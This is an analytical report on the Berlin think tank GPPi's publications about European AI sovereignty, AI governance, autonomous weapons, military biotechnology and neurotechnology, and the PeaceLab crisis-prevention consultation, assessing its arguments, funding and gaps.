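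The comparison with water and electricity conveys the danger well but is a weak guide to the remedy. A country can run its own waterworks for decades with much the same technology, whereas an AI model that was excellent last year may be mediocre now. A third stack would need heavy spending every year and might still not catch up. The European Commission seems to have reached a similar view. In *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, for the German site netzpolitik.org, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported that the Commission is now backing the use of AI in industry instead of developing its own high-performance models. She also found that its plans for sovereign cloud services could still let American companies take part.

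The remaining choice is how to get strong European companies into the American consortia. Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens had all shown some interest, according to GPPi. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, told the Commerce Department in its *Response to the Request for Information on the American AI Export Program* (2025) that European technology would make the packages more competitive. It probably would, and the companies would gain sales around the world. But those sales would also strengthen the American stack that Europe is trying to depend on less. GPPi mentions this risk for national champions when it discusses reading the program as a trade weapon, but not when it suggests promoting European companies as members.

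### Can Europe rely on American companies?

Jakob Hensing, GPPi's head of political economy, has gone further towards an answer in commentaries he wrote alone or with others. *Europe Will Never Be an AI Superpower*, of 30 June 2026, advises Europe to drop its "AI superpower delusions" and act as a middle power, meaning that it should build on its distinctive strengths, gain leverage together with other middle powers and experiment with alternative ways of developing AI.

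*Europäische KI-Souveränität: Warum der Weg über die USA führt* ("European AI sovereignty: why the path leads through the USA") followed three weeks later. It argues that the most realistic way for Europe to gain more freedom of action in technology is to build reliable relationships with the leading American companies. The commentary calls this paradoxical and adds that Europe should develop its own strengths in AI at the same time.

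The July commentary and the August article could be combined into a plan for the next few years. Europe could buy the best American models while investing in a few layers of its own technology, and neither piece recommends cutting ties or giving up on European technology. They disagree about the effect of close ties with American companies. Hensing sees them as a route to sovereignty, while the article says access brings deeper dependence and exposure to coercion. GPPi's own definition of technological sovereignty supports the article's view, because even a country with access to a good product is not sovereign if its supplier can coerce it.

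The US government tested both positions in 2026 when it imposed, and later lifted, export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. GPPi's article describes American use of such controls as "somewhat erratic". By then, access to AI models had become a matter of national security as well as economic autonomy, according to *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW.

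The restrictions are a serious problem for the July commentary. A European customer can have an excellent relationship with an American laboratory and still lose access, because Washington makes the decision. Benner used the same reasoning against Huawei in 2018, when he argued that the company's honesty mattered less than who could give it orders. American companies have the advantage over Chinese ones that they can challenge their government in court, but a hospital or ministry that has built its work around a model cannot wait a year for a judgment.

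However, the government lifted the controls, and American laboratories have strong financial reasons to oppose new ones. A European model would have stayed available throughout, but its users would have had weaker technology before, during and after the restrictions. Europe can therefore draw a narrower lesson from the episode than to stop buying American models: buyers need a fallback, such as an open-weight model on their own servers, even if they have a good relationship with the supplier.

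The companies' closeness to Trump makes it harder still to treat them as partners separate from their government. Hensing had taken up this subject in *Beyond the Antichrist and the Kill Switch*, which the American-German Institute in Washington published on 5 January 2026. A "kill switch" is the power to turn off technology that another country relies on. The January commentary starts from the public embrace between the administration and tech industry leaders, and discusses what the industry wants and what American "tech statecraft" means for Europe. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Der Weg zur digitalen Autonomie* (2026) concluded that these ties make Europe's dependence riskier and that the EU has to change course. If that is right, the July commentary needs to explain what would make the relationships reliable, since the companies' goodwill would not be enough.

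### Working with other middle powers

GPPi's main project in this field, "Toward Technological Sovereignty", runs from January to December 2026 and is funded by the German Foreign Office. Benner, Hensing and Florian Klumpp are looking for partners beyond the United States. They want to deepen cooperation with the United Kingdom, India and Brazil and work out how to handle the changing relationship with Washington. The project covers AI, biotechnology and quantum technologies.

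GPPi planned much of the work as meetings, including bilateral talks with the partner countries, exchanges at events such as the Munich Security Conference, and sessions in Berlin for people from government, industry and research. It also promised analysis. Halfway through the year, the project's page still described plans and listed no results. Hensing's June and July commentaries cover the same questions and are probably part of the output, but they are not much for a year-long project unless the meetings produced something that GPPi has not made public.

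The idea is attractive because several middle powers together would form a bigger market and be harder to coerce than any one of them alone. But they don't necessarily want the same things. GPPi lists Brazil both as a partner and as a market where American and Chinese companies are likely to compete. A Brazilian government choosing between a subsidised American package and cheap Chinese models would need a concrete reason to wait for a European alternative, and GPPi has yet to say what Europe would offer.

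Aline Blankertz (2026) of the SINE Foundation argued in *Digitale Souveränität* that the EU's sovereignty plans copy Trump's belief in the right of the strongest and even deepen dependence. She called for solidarity and collective self-determination, with digital technology serving the common good. GPPi's interest in partnerships partly meets this criticism, but it still wants partners for leverage, while Blankertz wants a different purpose as well as more allies.

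### Private laboratories and AI safety

GPPi has written much more about who has access to AI than about whether AI is safe. The clearest exception is *Wir überlassen die gefährlichste Technologie der Welt privaten Laboren* ("We are leaving the most dangerous technology in the world to private laboratories"), a German commentary that GPPi listed in the second half of 2026. It accuses Trump and the American tech elite of opposing any effective control of AI just as scepticism about the technology is becoming mainstream.

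The controls on Anthropic's models restricted access from abroad. Export controls don't govern how a laboratory tests a model or when it stops training one, so they don't contradict the commentary's accusation that the laboratories are poorly controlled. The accusation is harder to reconcile with Hensing's advice in July. If it is right, following that advice would tie Europe more closely to companies whose products it has good reason to fear. Being a large customer might give Europe some say over safety, but only if it made safety a condition of buying.

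Europe would also need to be able to test the technology it buys. IFP recommends that American export packages include tools for buyers to evaluate the models themselves, so that foreign governments have grounds to trust them. GPPi's August article lists cybersecurity as one layer of the stack but doesn't discuss whether Europeans could do this testing.

In a July 2025 policy brief on biotechnology, listed among Hensing's publications, GPPi warns that AI is speeding up advances in synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, and that these advances are making the field easier to enter. GPPi treats this as a security problem because the same techniques can be used for medicine or weapons.

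GPPi's most substantial work on AI governance is *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a 37-page report on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated the treaty to protect human rights and democracy, and countries outside Europe can join it. Wade Hoxtell, GPPi's head of operations, wrote the report for ENSURED, a research project that examines how effective, robust and democratic global institutions are.

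Hoxtell found that compromises in the negotiations had made the treaty more robust, because they left it open to countries around the world and adaptable to new technology. But only a fairly narrow group of like-minded states took part, China was absent, and groups outside government had a limited role, which all weakened the treaty's claim to democratic legitimacy. Its value will depend on whether countries beyond Europe ratify it, how governments apply its principles at home, and whether the follow-up meetings hold them to account.

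Compromise may attract more members to a treaty by requiring less of them, but a long list of ratifications would not show that any government had changed its behaviour. In a policy brief the following month, *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2025), Hoxtell urged the EU to use its central role in the treaty to turn it into a "living foundation" for global rules, but acknowledged that geopolitical competition could damage its credibility. The American scheme is part of that competition and gives governments a reason to put access to technology ahead of common rules.

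GPPi has paid far less attention to rules within Europe. The recent publications on its technology programme's page and Hensing's list, which goes back to February 2025, include no piece devoted to the EU's AI Act or Germany's planned AI Security Institute. They also include no study of technical AI safety, such as how to test advanced models or keep them under human control. Gahntz worked on the AI Act proposal and belongs to the Commission's Frontier AI Expert Forum, so a lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the gap. Funding may be part of the reason, because the Foreign Office, GPPi's largest public funder, has more use for research on foreign powers than on a European product safety law.

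## What has GPPi done on military technology and crisis prevention?

GPPi has published very little on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It has looked more closely at the military uses of biotechnology and neurotechnology. Its biggest effort in security policy, the PeaceLab debate on crisis prevention, hardly dealt with technology.

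### Autonomous weapons

GPPi's main publication on autonomous weapons is more than eleven years old and was written by seven fellows of Global Governance Futures, not by GPPi staff. The programme, which GPPi launched in 2009 with the Robert Bosch Stiftung, brought together young professionals from several countries to think ten years ahead. This round had 25 fellows, five each from Germany, China, Japan, India and the United States. The seven included an epidemiologist, an economist at Deutsche Bank and a consultant who worked with the US Defense Department. GPPi staff commented on the text and GPPi published it, but the recommendations are the fellows' own.

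In *The Future of Weaponized Unmanned Systems* (2015), Asano, El-Sayed and colleagues warned that enemies could hack autonomous weapons or mislead them with false signals, and that nobody had settled who would be responsible for deaths the weapons caused. They wanted a treaty to regulate semi-autonomous weapons and ban fully autonomous ones. They also wanted governments, companies and academics to work out standards together under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They argued that public debate should distinguish delivery drones from armed ones, partly because companies would then have less reason to fight regulation.

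The ban depends on a distinction between fully autonomous and simple autonomous weapons, which the fellows did not define. They wrote that no fully autonomous weapons existed yet but that simple ones did, such as the systems that protect military vehicles from incoming fire. A ban would have to exempt or abolish the simple ones. The fellows accepted that governments would struggle to agree on definitions.

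Ten years later, governments were still discussing whether to have binding rules at all. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, called the end of 2026 a critical juncture because the UN expert group's mandate on these weapons expires then and the convention's review conference is due. States have to decide whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing talks. GPPi's staff do not appear to have taken a position, and the institute's technology programme lists no project on the subject.

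### Biotechnology

GPPi's staff have written about other military technologies, beginning with the July 2025 brief on biotechnology, which the Foreign Office paid for. *Biotechnology* (Klumpp, Alexander and Hensing, 2025) describes medicine that could help soldiers cope with fatigue and recover faster from wounds, and synthetic materials that could make equipment tougher or replace jet fuel. The medical data behind such treatments is also a risk, because an enemy who knew which diseases a soldier was susceptible to could in theory design a weapon against that soldier, though the cost is still prohibitive.

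The brief gives more space to dangerous pathogens, which a state or terrorist group might release on purpose or a laboratory might release by accident. Large language models add to the danger because they can turn scattered public information into steps a beginner can follow, and they are good at solving laboratory problems, although in 2025 experts disagreed about whether they could replace hands-on training. Specialised models trained on biological data add to it because they can design new proteins, but at the time they needed skilled users and were limited by a shortage of good data. Klumpp and colleagues expected that more people could use these tools as AI improved. AI has improved a great deal in the seventeen months since, so the brief probably understates the present risk. AI can also help detect threats sooner.

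On military uses, the brief asks Germany and the EU to decide what capabilities they want and to monitor what others are doing. That is a request to think about the matter more than a policy. The advice on pathogens is more specific:

- compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and of the customers who place them
- safeguards against the use of AI to develop biological weapons
- better systems for spotting outbreaks and tracing an attack to its source

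Klumpp and colleagues add that European safeguards may achieve little if other countries don't adopt them, and could hold back European companies.

In the brief, GPPi also questions whether Germany's biosecurity programme abroad, which cost 60 million euros between 2013 and 2022, can cope with the new technology. The Foreign Office runs the programme and paid for the brief, so GPPi is criticising its funder's work. The criticism is mild, though, and the brief does not evaluate the programme.

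### Neurotechnology

The following month, GPPi published a longer study of neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or stimulate activity in the brain and nervous system. Doctors use most of these devices to treat patients, for example to restore speech after a severe stroke. A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine almost in real time.

Hensing and Schlecht (2025) write in *Action Potentials* that AI makes much of this possible. Machine learning finds patterns in noisy brain signals and helps choose the right stimulus. In "shared control", the device detects what the user wants and an AI agent carries out part of the task. The main obstacle is data, since most recordings come from patients in clinics. That is a particular problem for armed forces, whose soldiers are mostly healthy.

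Hensing and Schlecht expect the main military uses to be improving soldiers' performance and making machines easier to control. Soldiers might handle stress better, learn complex tasks faster and steer vehicles or robots more intuitively. More speculatively, they might communicate silently from brain to brain. The same techniques could impair an enemy's thinking or aid coercive interrogations, and attackers could hack the devices soldiers wear.

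The study leaves open whether weapons of this kind already exist. Since 2016, more than 130 American officials have reported pain and pressure in the head, known as "Havana syndrome". Some people suspected a directed-energy weapon, but investigators have not agreed on a cause.

Hensing and Schlecht want Germany and Europe to become leaders in the "responsible military use" of neurotechnology. They argue that governments should fund research with both civilian and military uses, work more closely with NATO partners, and keep sensitive knowledge from potential adversaries. They criticise German universities whose "civilian clauses" rule out military research, calling this approach out of step with a field in which the American and Chinese armed forces are deeply involved. They also call on Europe to start a global process to agree on ethical norms for using neurotechnology in war.

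Hensing and Schlecht want Europe to develop the technology and negotiate limits on it at the same time, whereas the fellows proposed in 2015 to ban a class of weapons before anyone had built it. Hensing and Schlecht argue that Europe will have little influence over a technology it does not make. That is plausible, but military success would also create companies and military units with an interest in loose limits.

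Hensing and Schlecht do not say where those limits should lie. They doubt that a categorical ban on weapons aimed at the nervous system, which an early UNESCO draft contained, would adequately reflect the ethics of war. If the only alternative is to kill an enemy fighter, they argue, killing is not obviously more defensible than using such a weapon. That is true of a single encounter, but their argument does not address another reason for a ban, which is that an army might more readily use a weapon that leaves no bodies, including against civilians.

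In November 2025, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), published its own primer on military neurotechnology. Germany helps fund the programme that produced it, but nothing links the primer to GPPi's study.

### Seeing a crisis coming

Crisis early warning means using data and expert judgement to spot a coming conflict early enough for governments to act. Statistical models learn which conditions came before violence in the past, such as recent fighting, war in a neighbouring country or poverty. They then estimate, for each country, the probability of violence or the number of deaths in the coming months.

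The models work best where people are already fighting, because a war under way this month will probably continue next month. They are much weaker at predicting a new war in a peaceful country, which is what prevention most needs. New wars are rare, so even a good model raises many false alarms. If war breaks out next year in 2 out of 100 peaceful countries, a model that catches both but wrongly flags a tenth of the others will raise about twelve alarms, ten of them false. Diplomats also need more than a probability to decide what to do.

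In Global Governance Futures, the fellows used scenarios to explore how a crisis might unfold. They chose the most important factors, gave each one an outcome, and wrote an imagined history of the next ten years based on those outcomes. Asano and colleagues used 15 factors, from hacking to defence budgets, and wrote two histories of the period to 2025.

In one of them, China and Japan quarrel over oil in the East China Sea and fail to set up a joint mechanism for managing crises. In April 2020, the Chinese military loses contact with a drone near the disputed islands. As programmed, it takes the shortest way home, through airspace that Japan controls. Japanese forces bring it down, China treats this as aggression, and the two countries come close to war before India, Australia and South Korea mediate.

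A model trained on past wars would have had no example of a crisis that began with a drone flying itself home. The scenario shows how such a crisis could begin without anyone wanting it, and when governments could have prevented it. A working hotline between Beijing and Tokyo might have been enough. Yet the fellows' recommendations do not include a hotline, even though the need for one is the scenario's most useful lesson.

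Scenarios also lack probabilities, and a vivid story can seem likelier than it is. This one contains a contradiction that a model would have prevented. The fellows' table of factors describes enforcement as "certain" in both futures, although in one of them states never agree on enforceable treaties.

People also tend to imagine more of what already worries them. In 2015 they worried about the Islamic State, and the fellows invented a successor to it with more than 100,000 fighters. Neither history includes a major war in Europe, although fighting in eastern Ukraine had begun the year before. The fellows called their scenarios potential histories, not predictions, so events could not prove them wrong. But a government that had prepared only for these two futures would have been unprepared for a major European war. GPPi has since used similar tools in other projects.

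Governments often fail to act on warnings they already have, so better forecasting would solve only part of the problem. Before the violence that followed Kenya's election in December 2007, analysts had described the dangerous ethnic tensions there, but their warnings had too little political influence.

Some of the reasons are practical. *Weit genug gedacht* ("Thought through far enough?"), a review of PeaceLab by its two organisers at GPPi (Brockmeier and Rotmann 2019), reports complaints that many German embassies had only one or two political officers and that single officials in Berlin covered several countries. Current crises also take up the time and money that prevention would need. Participants suggested that ministries regularly discuss possible scenarios together, so that they recognise turning points in a conflict. Political incentives are harder to change, because a minister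 has little to show for preventing a war, and ignoring a warning usually turns out to have been right.

### PeaceLab and the 2017 guidelines

PeaceLab grew out of a debate about Germany's role in the world. In 2014, the president and the foreign and defence ministers called on the country to take more responsibility abroad. The government later set out to replace its 2004 action plan on civilian crisis prevention with new guidelines, and the Foreign Office paid GPPi to run a public debate on what they should contain. Humanistische Union, a German civil rights organisation, partly credits this consultation to years of pressure from civil society groups.

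Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then foreign minister, opened the debate in July 2016. GPPi edited a blog and summarised the arguments, while more than two dozen organisations held conferences and workshops. The organisers had expected five or six events and just under 50 blog posts. According to GPPi's *A Fresh Look at Crisis Prevention* (2017), there were 27 events and 132 posts, and more than 1,500 people took part. Academics made up a third of the blog's authors, people from civil society about a quarter, and officials 17 percent.

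The cabinet adopted the guidelines on 14 June 2017. Sigmar Gabriel, by then foreign minister, wrote in a foreword to GPPi's summary that they reflected many of the debate's proposals. Ministers tend to say this when thanking contributors, but one of GPPi's own proposals can be compared with the result. In 2016, GPPi suggested a separate body in which ministries would coordinate early warning and early action, and a separate budget for prevention, so that neither had to compete with current crises. The guidelines made prioritizing prevention a core principle and promised regular "horizon scanning", a joint search by ministries for coming risks. Brockmeier and Rotmann's account of the government's concrete promises mentions neither the separate body nor the budget.

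GPPi's aim appeared in a government document, but the mechanisms GPPi wanted apparently did not. Most participants also wanted more prevention, so the aim was not GPPi's alone.

GPPi also took sides in the debate it was running. Many peace groups demanded "civilian primacy", which would put civilian methods ahead of military ones. Philipp Rotmann, one of GPPi's directors, rejected this and argued that Germany needed to invest in both. Opponents of civilian primacy called for a "primacy of politics", under which a political strategy for each conflict would determine the tools. The guidelines adopted the primacy of politics. Rotmann had well-known allies, including the Hamburg historian Klaus Naumann, and there is no evidence that GPPi's role as organiser decided the outcome. It would still have been better for the organiser to stay neutral.

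The blog continued after 2017 because participants wanted a permanent forum. From 2018 it hosted debates to accompany three new government strategies, on reforming security forces abroad, supporting the rule of law and dealing with past crimes. According to PeaceLab's website, GPPi ran the platform until June 2021, and the Foreign Office planned to continue it from then on. In September 2024, the government's advisory board on crisis prevention, the Beirat Zivile Krisenprävention und Friedensförderung (2024), called for a full revision of the 2017 guidelines and a review of how the government had carried them out.

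### Can a ministry pay for its own critics?

The Foreign Office funded a debate about its own policy, which may have narrowed the criticism. Brockmeier and Rotmann come close to conceding this when they write that established civil society groups have no incentive to criticise their main government funders too clearly. Contributors rarely attacked German policy towards a particular country, and hardly anyone gave a budget or staffing figure against which to measure the government. Experts on military strategy barely took part. Brockmeier and Rotmann attribute this partly to the Defence Ministry and parts of the Foreign Office, which had not signalled that strategic questions were welcome.

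There were other causes besides money. Many contributors knew too little about how ministries work to make precise demands, and few diplomats, police officers or soldiers serving abroad joined in. GPPi did include hostile views. Its summary, which the Foreign Office also paid for, quotes a member of parliament from the Left party who wanted to push back against the military's dominance of foreign policy.

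GPPi's own sharpest criticism came in a review by Brockmeier and Rotmann, published in an academic journal two years after the government had adopted the guidelines. The review found that the guidelines contained more than 50 commitments but no concrete goals or clear priorities. The ministry's funding seems to have limited the questions more than the answers. The consultation was about general guidelines, so it invited general replies and offered no obvious place to ask whether German policy in Mali was working.
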